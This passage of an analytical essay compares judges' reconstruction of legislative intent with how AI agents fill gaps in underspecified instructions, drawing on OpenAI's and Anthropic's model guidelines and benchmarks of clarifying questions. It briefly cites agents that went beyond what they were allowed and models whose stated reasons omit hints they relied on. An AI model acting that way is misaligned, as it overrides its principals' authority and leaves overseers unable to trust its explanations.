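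The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates do better when they have already discussed the subject with the patient. The 2006 review found no significant improvement, and surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin. *I Wish I Knew*, a recent study of older couples, suggests that such talks only make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study of fifty pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with much greater accuracy. In a 1997 study, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. If hearing someone reason aloud helps, a judge might learn something from reading a legislative debate, but these studies are too small and their settings too different from a court to prove it.

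A judge is in some ways worse placed than a surrogate. She never met the legislators, there were a hundred of them, and the cases that reach her are mostly ones that lawyers thought worth fighting over. Surrogates are more accurate in extreme scenarios, which few appeals involve. But a judge also has weeks to think, a written record, and two lawyers whose job is to show her where she is wrong. The 68% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often judges are right. It is better evidence that people who know someone well and want to get the answer right can still be wrong about a third of the time.

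The stroke study also suggests that a general rule about what most people want can be more accurate than one person's attempt to imagine what another would want. Some researchers have proposed computer programs that would predict a patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea, though surrogates wanted to keep control of how treatment decisions are made.

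### Elhauge's default rules

In *Statutory Default Rules*, the law professor Einer Elhauge (2008) recommends that courts fill gaps in statutes with general default rules, which apply when a text leaves a question unsettled. If a contract doesn't say when the buyer must pay, for example, courts hold that payment is due on delivery, because most buyers and sellers would want that. Elhauge thinks judges who fill gaps in statutes in a similar way remain honest agents of the legislature, even when its instructions don't settle the question.

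He wants the rules to satisfy what he calls "enactable preferences," meaning whatever would become law if the legislature took up the question. These differ from what most legislators privately want because they also depend on committees, vetoes and the need to win elections. Judges apply his rules in a fixed order, and only when the statute's meaning is unclear.

In Elhauge's account, a judge should first follow what today's legislature would enact, if official action reliably shows it. He argues that this is consistent with being an agent of the enacting legislature, because legislators would choose the rule themselves. Courts are always interpreting far more old statutes than new ones, so legislators gain more from influencing how courts read all of them while in office than from influencing how courts read a few of them after leaving. Official action can be a later statute in the same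 area or an agency's interpretation. If the imaginary Lake Commission had held hearings in 1925 and ruled that seaplanes needed lamps, Elhauge's judge would normally follow that ruling without reading the debates of 1895.

The law professor Elizabeth Garrett doubted that legislators would accept this bargain. In *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules* (2009), her review of Elhauge's book, she argued that they care most about the laws they have spent years drafting, and observed that no legislature had ever told courts to follow the current legislature's preferences. Elhauge concedes that legislators would like judges to follow their current preferences while they are in office and their old intentions afterwards.

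Her main criticism was that nobody can say what a legislature would enact until it enacts something. Legislators vote on packages, like the lamp bill with the marsh road, so the same Congress might pass either of two conflicting policies depending on what else was in the package. She used Elhauge's own best example, *Chevron* (1984), in which the Supreme Court accepted the Reagan administration's view that a "stationary source" of pollution could mean a whole plant rather than a single smokestack. Garrett asked whether the Democratic House would have passed that definition, and whether Reagan would have signed the older one. Possibly neither could have become law. She concluded that an agency's reading shows what the executive branch can do without being stopped, not what Congress would pass.

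Other scholars had argued that when courts read statutes expansively, Congress becomes more polarised and finds it harder to pass major laws. Droske, in *Congressional Polarization Due to Maximizing Political Satisfaction*, thinks Elhauge's first step has the same effect. This is plausible because a moderate has less reason to vote for a limited bill if judges may later apply the wishes of a more ambitious legislature.

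Elhauge also claimed that American courts already followed his rules. His main evidence was *Chevron*, which told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), which removed his best evidence that courts follow his first rule, though he can still argue that they should.

If official action doesn't reveal current preferences, the judge estimates what the enacting legislature would have enacted. This is close to imaginative reconstruction, and a reviewer quoted by Elhauge's publisher credits him with rehabilitating Hand's method. But Elhauge's judge doesn't always choose the most likely answer. Elhauge imagines a statute with three possible readings, where there is a 40% chance that the legislature would have enacted the right-wing reading, a 35% chance for the left-wing one and a 25% chance for the moderate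 one. He would choose the moderate reading, although it is the least likely.

Suppose the moderate reading lies halfway between the other two, and count an error of 1 for a reading one step away from what the legislature would have enacted and 2 for a reading two steps away. The right-wing reading then has an expected error of 0.95 (35% of 2, plus 25% of 1), and the left-wing reading has one of 1.05. The moderate reading has the lowest expected error, 0.75, because it is never more than one step away.

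Garrett found the reasoning persuasive but said it had "an air of unreality." Judges can't measure such chances precisely, and people disagree about which reading is moderate. Sometimes, as with the one-dollar fine for the pilot, the moderate option isn't available to the judge.

When both the current and the enacting legislature's preferences are unclear, Elhauge's judge may try to provoke the legislature into answering by ruling against the side that is better able to get it to correct her. Elhauge permits this only if one ruling is much more likely than the other to draw a correction, and if the harm in the meantime is acceptable. He thinks this explains why courts read doubtful criminal statutes in favour of the accused. Legislators are likely to listen to prosecutors who lose, but few take up the cause of convicted criminals. His other examples include *Hamdan*, a Supreme Court decision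 in favour of Guantanamo detainees, to which Congress responded with a new statute.

On this approach, the judge would probably let the pilot go, because the state can easily ask for an amendment. But if the pilot flies for an airmail company with allies in the legislature, and only a few rowers want lamps, ruling against the pilot might be the quickest way to get an answer from the legislature. Garrett's strongest objection was that judges aren't good at this kind of political analysis. She predicted that political scientists would be in great demand as expert witnesses.

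Elhauge replies that a court's ruling affects the chance that the legislature will correct it whether or not the judge considers that effect, so a rough estimate is better than none unless judges do worse than random guessing. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about judges' competence, but it doesn't explain why the airmail pilot should pay a fine, and perhaps hire a lobbyist, so that everyone else can learn what the legislature thinks.

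Garrett also noticed that courts don't always behave as the theory predicts. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration couldn't regulate cigarettes. A ruling for the agency would have left the powerful tobacco lobby to ask Congress to change the law, as Elhauge's third step seems to require. Instead, the supporters of regulation had to ask, and Congress didn't give the agency that power until 2009.

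If nothing else works, Elhauge would have judges fall back on state law or on common-law and constitutional principles. Garrett thought this last group of rules the least convincing, because it depends on views about good government that many people reject.

### What it costs to ask a legislature

The housekeeper's servant can ask a question in a minute, and an AI agent can often ask its user in seconds. A court has to decide the case first and then wait for an override, which is a later statute that reverses the court's reading of an earlier one.

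Congress overrides the Supreme Court's interpretations of statutes more often than scholars once thought. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, found that Congress overrode 275 decisions in that period. They counted a decision as overridden if a statute overruled it, changed its result or changed its consequences for later cases. Overrides peaked in the 1990s, partly because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 overrode as many as twelve decisions, and fell sharply after 1998.

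Most of these statutes updated an area of law, often years or decades after the decisions they displaced, and weren't replies to the Court in the ordinary sense. Only a minority were what Christiansen and Eskridge call "restorative" overrides, in which Congress tells the Court that it got the statute wrong. In *The Conscious Congress*, Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo (2015) compare these overrides to scolding a servant who has brought home the wrong soupmeat.

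Christiansen and his colleagues were answering James Buatti and Richard Hasen, who wanted to count only overrides in which Congress expressly dealt with the Court's decision. They objected that a sponsor may keep quiet about the Court for political reasons, and that the balance of power depends on whose view prevails. They are right about the balance of power, but Buatti and Hasen's narrower count is closer to what a judge needs to know when deciding whether to ask Congress, because a statute that happens to replace her ruling thirty years later is hardly a response to it.

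The two sides agreed that overrides had declined. Hasen blamed polarisation between the parties, whereas Christiansen and his colleagues put much of the blame on Congress's turn to subjects such as national security, where courts matter less. In 2014 Christiansen and Eskridge had written that if Congress did not override *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013) within the decade, that would suggest a lasting decline. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had urged Congress to override the decision, which concerned workplace harassment and had several of the features they associated with overrides. Congress did not override it, though one case is thin evidence. Roll Call reported in *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026) that Democrats were still frustrated after more than a decade of trying to pass a new Voting Rights Act. Their effort shows how long a motivated group can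 wait, although it isn't an attempted override in the same sense, because the decision that started it was constitutional.

In the model, a judge who declines to act loses 5 if the legislature replies and 15 if it never does. Elhauge calculated from an earlier study that Congress overrides 6% to 8% of the Supreme Court's readings of statutes. If the chance of a reply is 7%, the judge's expected loss from declining to act is 14.3, so guessing is better when the guess is more than about 71% likely to be right, compared with 90% when a reply was certain.

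That 7% is probably too low, because it includes decisions that Congress was happy with. Elhauge suggests that Congress might override 60% to 90% of the rulings that courts design to provoke it. If the true figure were 75%, the expected loss from asking would be 7.5 and the threshold would be 85%. But he had no data for his estimate, and Garrett pointed out that courts use the supposedly provocative rules all the time, so a rate that high is hard to reconcile with how few overrides there are. The legislature can also correct some wrong guesses, which makes the expected loss from guessing a little smaller than the model assumes.

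Congress listens to some people much more readily than others. Christiansen and Eskridge found the Justice Department or another federal agency noticeably involved in 70% of the overrides, and Congress took the agency's side in three-quarters of those. Congress was also more likely to override a decision if a justice had invited it to. They don't claim that the invitations caused the overrides, since justices may write them when they already expect Congress to be sympathetic.

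Courts may overlook even a clear reply from the legislature. Judicature's *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides* reports that courts often keep relying on precedents that Congress has overridden. Lawyers and judges look up the old case and miss the new statute.

Elhauge also hopes that legislators who know in advance how courts will resolve an unclear statute can write a clearer one. In 1983 Posner had asked for evidence that drafters in Congress knew the courts' rules at all. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman supplied some in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, a survey of 137 congressional staff who worked on drafting legislation, published in 2013 and 2014. The staff knew and used some of the canons, but they were unaware of others or rejected them. Many knew *Chevron* by name, but the staff also said that they often repeated themselves on purpose, although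 courts presume that every word in a statute adds something.

The survey covers staff rather than members of Congress, and people don't always describe their own work accurately. Still, it makes Elhauge's hope look optimistic, because drafters may not notice when a judge reads a statute oddly to teach them a lesson.

Christiansen and Eskridge proposed a way to make it easier for the justices to ask Congress a question. If six justices certified a question, and the committees in both houses reported a bill to answer it, each house would have to vote on the bill under fast-track rules without a filibuster. This would be a more open version of the Roman practice of writing to the emperor, though the answer would still come from a different Congress than the one that passed the statute.

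### When the legislature says nothing

Courts sometimes treat a legislature's silence after a decision as a sign of approval. How strong a sign it is depends on how often the legislature overrides decisions it dislikes. Suppose a court hands down 200 decisions, and the legislature likes half of them. If it overrides 20 of the 100 it dislikes, it stays silent about 180, of which it likes 100. Silence then raises the chance that it approves of a decision from 50% to about 56%. If it overrode 75 instead, silence would raise the chance to 80%.

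Even legislators who know about a decision and dislike it may have more urgent business, or may disagree about what should replace it. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, which covers 1946 to 1990, found that Congress was more likely to override a decision the further it lay from the views of the legislators whose votes were pivotal. Silence is therefore some evidence that those few legislators could tolerate a decision. It is much weaker evidence of what the majority thought, because they may have wanted a change that a committee chairman blocked.

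*Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983) shows how hard it is to interpret Congress's silence, even when Congress plainly knew about the issue. The Internal Revenue Service had denied tax exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race. Over twelve years, members introduced thirteen bills to reverse that policy, and none passed. The Supreme Court took this as strong evidence that Congress agreed with the policy. Elhauge thinks Congress also saw no need to confirm it by statute, because it expected the Court to settle the matter. But Garrett points out that opponents restricted the policy's enforcement through amendments to spending bills. Congress may have approved of the policy, or neither side may have had the votes to settle it.

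The Court also gives extra weight to its own past readings of statutes, reasoning that anyone who dislikes them can take the complaint "across the street" to Congress. Christiansen and colleagues defend this practice on the ground that Congress can change a statute far more easily than the country can amend the Constitution. They don't infer approval from Congress's inaction, partly because they regard Easterbrook's criticism of that inference as devastating. Their defence depends only on Congress being able to respond, and it becomes harder to maintain as Congress overrides the Court less often.

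## Reconstructing the principal's wishes as a rule for AI agents

An AI agent can ask its user a question far more easily than a court can ask Congress, but an agent that asked about everything would save its user little work. It therefore needs a rule for situations that its instructions don't cover. An obvious candidate is to apply Posner's method to a different principal and do what that principal would have wanted. The principal is usually the user, although the user's employer and the company that supplies the agent may also have a say.

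Many instructions to agents are underspecified, meaning they leave open a choice that matters to the person who gave them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't say which platform to use, which customers to approach or how to sell to them. The agent might make the money by selling counterfeit handbags, which the instruction doesn't rule out even though nearly every user would object.

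The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had already compared such instructions to incomplete contracts, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). People who sign a contract can't list everything that might happen, so they rely on courts and customs to supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discussed a robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room and finds a vase in its path. A human worker would walk round the vase even if nobody had mentioned it, because he knows what employers expect and that he could face legal consequences for breaking it. They concluded that designers need some way to give AI systems the guidance that a worker gets from law and custom.

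The comparison with contracts shows why longer instructions won't solve the problem, as Lieber had seen with his soupmeat example. It helps less in deciding whose wishes should fill the gap. A court that supplies a missing contract term has to consider both parties, whereas an instruction to an AI agent comes from the principal alone. If the vase belongs to a neighbour, a rule based only on the principal's wishes leaves out the neighbour.

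### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions" about what the user wants, and ask questions where that would help. OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to this advice.

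The notes also describe rules that OpenAI added in September 2025 for agents that act in the world. They compare the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. It may act only with the user's "explicit or implicit agreement" on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. It should prefer reversible steps, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. OpenAI's 2026 post *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company expects a model with underspecified instructions to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects."

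OpenAI therefore wants its models to guess about details but to stay within the scope the user has agreed to. However, a user who leaves out a detail has often left the scope unclear too. In the desktop example, "clean up" could mean sorting the files or deleting the duplicates, and only deleting them requires permission to destroy anything.

Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. It wants Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider the goal behind it, and to respect unstated standards, such as the programming language of the rest of a project. It also wants Claude to avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, Anthropic suggests that Claude look for ways to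 keep working in the meantime. But it thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

Both companies have thus adopted a limited form of the rule. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the February 2025 version, the blogger thezvi agreed that a model has to follow implicit requests and the spirit of its rules for the system to work well, and thought that language models are good at this. But thezvi doubted that "do what I mean" would remain safe once models became capable enough and came under enough logical pressure. Purposivist judges face a milder form of this problem. A clever enough reader can justify going beyond almost any instruction by finding a suitable purpose behind it, and a more capable model will be better at finding one.

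### What legal scholars have proposed

Kolt draws on agency law, which expects an agent to read instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask the principal what they mean. Kolt notes that a principal may leave an instruction vague on purpose, because the agent will know more when the time comes to act. Each question also burdens the principal, and too many would defeat the point of having an agent. Kolt suggests holding AI agents to a duty of loyalty when they use their discretion, and training them to be uncertain about what their principals want, which should make them more willing to ask.

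Kolt uses agency law only as an analogy. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to pay for the damage, but Kolt doubts that fines or social disapproval would work on software. If he is right, a duty of loyalty will affect an AI agent only if its developers build the duty in, and the law will have to penalize those developers or the people who deploy the agent.

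Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, also propose borrowing judges' methods. They complain that developers write broad principles such as "uphold fairness" but explain them with only a few short scenarios. Courts have interpreted such phrases for centuries. An AI system might use textualist canons to decide which sources to consult about an unclear principle, or it might reason from purposes and general ideas of justice, though they think current systems can't yet do the second well. They deliberately don't choose between the two schools. That is reasonable in a survey, but a designer must still settle the dispute between Posner and Easterbrook, because the schools disagree most about cases that nobody foresaw.

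The best evidence that language models can guess what people wanted comes from contracts. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the text and a situation in which the term would matter. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice as often as chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and language models 88%. The models also did well on more than a hundred other contracts. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote a contract to favour the other side, the predictions changed accordingly, so the models weren't relying only on what contracts usually contain.

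These results are much better than the 68% accuracy of relatives who predicted patients' choices, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. But the models did best when the parties had agreed to something commercially normal, and were right only about 60% of the time when the hidden term was unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and one-third from the particular contract. A user with unusual wishes therefore has more reason to worry about a machine's guess than its overall accuracy suggests.

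Arbel and Hoffman compare a contract to a faint radio signal that a good receiver can restore. The comparison has the same weakness as Posner's garbled order. The parties had negotiated the hidden term, so the models were recovering an actual intention, not working out what the parties would have wanted in a case they had never considered. Arbel and Hoffman think that many terms the parties might have written, but didn't, are probably just as recoverable. That may be true of terms left out to save time, but it is less likely for terms that nobody could have imagined or, as Arbel and Hoffman recognise, terms that the parties avoided because they disagreed. A long contract also contains far more clues than a one-line instruction to an agent, although the agent can partly compensate by reading its user's files and earlier messages.

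Their method depends on people having made the contract. Suppose AI agents for a shop and a supplier negotiate a forty-page agreement overnight, and a dispute later arises that the agreement doesn't cover. A judge can't ask what the owners meant by clause 17, because neither of them has read it. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that intent may then "migrate upstream" to the instructions that the owners gave their agents, which courts would examine as they now examine letters and drafts. They don't claim to have worked out the doctrine. One problem is that if an owner told her agent to "get a good price on packaging", a judge would have almost no evidence from which to reconstruct her view of clause 17.

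### A test database with real customers in it

An engineer at an online shop tells her AI agent, "Delete the old test databases before tonight's release," and goes to bed. The release, a new version of the shop's software, starts at three in the morning. The agent finds nine old databases with "test" in their names. Eight contain only invented customers, but the ninth contains the names, addresses and orders of forty thousand real customers.

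Perhaps a colleague once copied real records into the ninth database to test something, and the engineer has forgotten. Or perhaps somebody misnamed the database years ago, and it holds the shop's only record of those orders.

An agent that reads the instruction literally deletes all nine databases, because the ninth is old and has "test" in its name. A textualist judge might disagree, because she would ask how a reasonable reader would understand "test databases" in context, and engineers don't normally use the phrase for the only copy of their customers' orders. But if a colleague made the ninth database for testing, it is a test database on almost any reading, whatever it contains. The agent can't tell from the wording whether the database was made for testing.

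In reconstruction, the agent asks what the engineer would have wanted if she had known about the records. If the database is a stray copy, she would probably be even keener to delete it than the others, since spare copies of personal data are a liability. If it is the only copy, she would be horrified to lose it. The agent therefore has to find out which it is. Suppose it finds that no program has used the database for two years, and that the first two hundred orders it checks also appear in the shop's main database. It might then put the chance that she would want the ninth database deleted at 95%, and under a simple version of the rule it would delete it.

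A more careful version doesn't. Posner's platoon commander asked what his superior would want him to do now that the radio had failed, and the agent can likewise ask what the engineer would want from an agent that was only 95% sure. Suppose that destroying the only copy would be a thousand times as bad as leaving an unneeded database in place until morning. By the earlier arithmetic for choosing between guessing and doing nothing, the agent should delete the database only if it is more than 99.9% sure. Two hundred matching orders out of many thousands can't make it that sure.

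A narrow reading of the agent's authority gives the same result without requiring the agent to decide what the engineer would have wanted. The engineer authorized the agent to remove disposable data. Its login might let it delete anything on the server, but being able to do something isn't the same as having permission. Kolt quotes Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, on this distinction as it applies to people entrusted with power. Someone who meant to let the agent destroy customer records would normally mention them, just as Barrett's parent would normally mention the amusement park. So the agent deletes the eight databases and leaves the ninth.

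The agent can also ask her. A message that she will read at breakfast hardly bothers her, while a phone call interrupts her sleep. An unused database seldom interferes with a release, so ordinarily the agent should delete the eight, send the message and let the release go ahead.

The choice is harder if the release will fail while the ninth database exists. If the agent saves a copy somewhere else and deletes the original, the engineer could restore it, but forty thousand people's addresses would have moved to a new place, possibly one that the shop's privacy rules forbid. Postponing the release would also do harm if the shop has advertised a sale for the morning. The agent should probably ring the engineer and ask, as the platoon commander would have done if his radio had worked. If she doesn't answer, it should look for a change it can easily undo, such as blocking the release software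 from reaching the ninth database. If there is none, it has to weigh a late release against the possible loss of the records, and a late release will usually do less harm.

### What the principal wants and what she has authorised

Suppose the agent also finds a message the engineer sent to a colleague last month, saying that she would love to be rid of the old copy of the orders but that the legal department had to look at it first. The message makes it almost certain that she wants the copy deleted, but it also shows that she hasn't authorised the deletion and may not have the power to.

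Whether a principal wants something and whether she has authorised it are separate questions, though people usually authorise what they want. People often have good reasons to keep a decision for themselves even when they know which way they will probably go. They may want to check one more fact, or other people may have a right to be consulted. A principal also has to decide how much authority to grant an agent before she knows which guesses it will make. She may refuse to let it delete customer records on its own judgment, knowing that this will sometimes delay a deletion she wants, because she can't tell the good guesses from the bad ones in advance.

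Anthropic's constitution includes a small example of the difference. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work. Claude should therefore point out other bugs it notices, but it needn't fix them. Its guess about what the user wants is a reason to mention those bugs, and the user decides whether Claude should fix them.

What a principal would have authorised is also different from what she did authorise. Suppose you give a neighbour your key to feed the cat while you're away. He notices that the kitchen needs painting and knows you'd have said yes if he had offered. Most people would still be annoyed to come home to a painted kitchen. The offer would have given you a chance to choose the colour or say you were about to replace the cupboards. Textualists make a similar complaint about relying on votes that never took place. Even when everyone knows how a vote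 would have gone, holding it gives people a chance to raise something nobody else had thought of.

Permission can be implicit. If the neighbour finds water pouring through the ceiling, he may turn off the supply. OpenAI allows for this when it accepts "implicit" agreement. The engineer implicitly agreed to the ordinary steps the job required, such as listing the databases and opening them to see what they contained.

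An agent can also guess wrong about what a principal has implicitly authorised, but it often has better evidence for this than for what she would want. It can look at what the engineer has approved before, what access she chose to give it and what the company's rules permit, and she can check its reasoning against the same records. A likely mistake is to read its authority too narrowly, which leaves work that the engineer can finish in the morning, whereas an agent that is wrong about her wishes may do something she can't repair.

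The best objection to a narrow reading is that it can make agents useless. The agent with $100,000 to invest has authority to trade but almost no details, and if it treated each missing detail as a missing permission, its user would have to make those decisions herself. So how narrowly an agent reads its authority should depend on what is at stake. It can choose the wording of an advertisement by guessing what the user would like, because she can change it later. To borrow another $100,000 in her name, it needs more than a good guess that she would approve.

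A second objection is that the developers' own rules may put explicit instructions first. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version ranked explicit instructions above implicit ones from the same source. On that ranking, the engineer's explicit order to delete test databases might override her unstated wish to keep customer records. But the ranking applies only when instructions conflict, and these conflict only if the order covers the ninth database, which the agent has to work out first.

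### Where the comparison with judges holds and where it fails

The largest difference is that the agent usually has one living principal, while the judge in the seaplane case had a hundred dead ones, who might have had no collective view. One person's wishes can't produce a voting cycle, and the engineer can tell the agent in the morning whether it guessed right. Reconstruction is therefore more accurate for agents than for judges. It is also less necessary, since Posner's judge guesses partly because she can't ask the legislators.

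The agent may still have to work out whose wishes count. In its September 2025 update, OpenAI gave its own most basic rules the highest authority, followed by the instructions of developers who build products on its models and then those of users. If the shop's management has forbidden agents to delete customer records, the engineer's wish to delete them doesn't count, even if the agent reconstructs it accurately. A company's management is also a group, so an agent trying to imagine what "the company" would have wanted may face the same problems as a judge trying to imagine what a legislature would have wanted.

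Judges also make their mistakes separately. When the appeals courts in Boston and Chicago disagreed about people who had never lost their civil rights, the Supreme Court could see that there was a problem. Copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake on the same night. Suppose ten thousand agents each find a puzzling database, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deleting it. If their mistakes are independent, they will delete about a hundred databases. If they all share one flaw, there is a 99% chance that they delete none and a 1% chance that they delete all ten thousand. The average loss is the same, but a business that restores lost data could handle a hundred cases but not ten thousand.

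Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between judges because models can share the same flaw. Arbel and Hoffman found that different models mostly gave the same answers about the hidden terms, and they could check those answers against the real terms. An agent that can't reach its principal has no such check, and a second copy of the agent may repeat its error. However, developers can correct a shared flaw everywhere at once, which no appeals court can do with judges.

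A judge publishes her reasons, the loser can appeal, and later judges have to take account of her decision, whereas an AI agent that deletes a database may leave only a log entry. Kolt and colleagues argue that giving reasons partly makes up for the public's inability to watch officials at work, and that AI systems should have to justify their decisions too. They also describe attempts to build collections of past decisions that would guide AI systems as precedents guide courts. Developers could add something like an appeal by delaying each deletion by a day.

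An agent's stated reasons would be worth less than a judge's if they weren't its real ones. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment in which researchers gave hints to AI models that explain their reasoning. In most settings, the models mentioned the hints less than 20% of the time when they had relied on them. Judges may also write opinions to defend conclusions they reached in other ways, as legal realists have long said. But a judge's opinion still binds her to some extent in the next case, whereas an agent's explanation binds it only if its designers arrange for that.

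The forty thousand customers have the most to lose, but none of them is the agent's principal. The pilot has a lawyer and a hearing in court, while the customers don't even know that the agent exists. Reconstruction protects them only as far as the engineer would have wanted to. If she would have liked the records gone because they showed that the shop had overcharged people, an agent that accurately reconstructed her wishes and followed them would help her hide the overcharging.

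Kolt argues for this reason that AI agents should be loyal to wider interests as well as to their users. But a duty to everyone gives an agent very little guidance and a lot of discretion. Kolt and colleagues propose a firmer standard, under which AI systems would be designed to obey, at a minimum, the laws that would bind a person doing the same job. A law on business records might forbid the deletion, and a privacy law might require it. The agent would first have to work out which country's laws apply, which is hard if the shop, the server and the customers are in different places.

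Finally, many of a court's mistakes can be corrected. The state can give the pilot back his ten dollars, and the legislature can amend the Act. But an AI agent can destroy a database before its user can read a warning. In a 1960 passage that Kolt quotes, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine whose actions are too fast and irrevocable to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

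But an agent, unlike a judge, can also leave a question open. If it leaves the ninth database alone overnight, it has usually decided nothing, and the engineer can still delete the database when she wakes up.

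## How AI agents behave when their instructions run out

An agent has to notice that something is odd before it can leave the ninth database alone or ask the engineer about it. If it can't reach her, it has to predict what she in particular would want. If the shop runs several agents under one rule about customer records, they need to read that rule the same way. Researchers tested all three abilities in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 OpenAI also described cases in which its agents had gone further than anyone had allowed.

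### Noticing what is missing

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 reports of bugs in real software, each detailed enough for an expert to fix the bug. They had a language model reduce each report to a vague summary. Six models then tried to fix the bugs using the full report, the summary alone, or the summary and the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

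Every model fixed more bugs from summarized reports when it asked questions, in one case 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to its success rate with full reports, reaching 89% of it, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. But the researchers had to make questions compulsory, because most models otherwise started work without asking any.

In a second test, each agent received either a full report or a summary and could decide whether to ask questions. An agent that asks about every summary and no full report scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50%. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74% and asked nothing about 44% of the summaries. When told that asking was critical to success, it scored 89%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the researchers encouraged it. Llama, once encouraged, asked questions in more than 90% of cases, whether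 or not anything was missing.

Those summaries were plainly vague, whereas a real instruction may lack just one detail. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two details from complete tasks, such as which dataset to use or what makes someone a "top" customer. The 285 resulting tasks involved using various online tools, doing office work at a simulated software company, or repairing code. The table shows results for three of the models they tested. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

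| Tasks | Model | Runs in which it asked | Success with nobody to ask | Success with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Online tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Online tools | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Office work | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 34% | 40% |
| Office work | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 29% | 35% |
| Office work | Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 32% | 36% |
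| Code repair | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Code repair | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Code repair | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed better than GPT-5.2 on the code repairs, but GPT-5.2 overtook it by asking questions. In 35 of the 100 code repairs, agents reliably worked out the missing detail by themselves. Asking helped much less on the office tasks, possibly in part because the questions were poor. A model that reviewed the questions judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary ones in 38% of the runs where it asked anything.

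Pu and colleagues also noticed that a vague detail can do more harm than a missing one. When they replaced a detail with words like "the file," agents often confidently chose the wrong file, whereas a missing detail may be easier to spot. The engineer's order has the same defect. "Old test databases" seems to describe the ninth database well, so the wording gives the agent no reason to ask.

Under the earlier model of when to guess and when to ask, an agent should ask less often as asking becomes more burdensome, and agents do. In 300 runs, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, and it asked 266 questions. In another 300, they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked 124 questions, and its gain from asking fell by about a third.

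Some gaps come to light only after work has begun, as the customer records did. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five such gaps. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how quick a stop had to be. Four models completed between 67% and 91% of the tasks when given all the information, but between 1% and 39% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it asked questions about 61% of the gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex asked questions about 14% of them.

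These figures make agents look worse than they would in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which guessing almost never succeeds, and an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If a task has four gaps and an agent has a 60% chance of asking about each, it will ask about all four in only 13% of attempts. Even so, a model that overlooks two gaps in five isn't ready to delete databases unsupervised. Trinh and colleagues found that rewarding a smaller model for well-aimed questions made it better at asking and at the tasks, including tasks of a kind it hadn't trained on.

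### Asking in time

An agent can also ask for clarification too late to benefit from it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information to agents at fixed points in their work. On one group of tasks with unclear goals, agents succeeded 40% of the time with no clarification and 80% with complete instructions. Clarifying the goal a tenth of the way through raised success to 78%, but doing so halfway through raised it only to 44%. Information about which data to use kept some value until about halfway, but seemed to do harm near the end, when agents that received it did worse than those that never did. Some groups of tasks were very small, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The pattern is still plausible, since an agent that has spent an hour on the wrong report gains little from learning which one its user wanted.

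In 300 sessions of simulated office work, agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, usually around the midpoint, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

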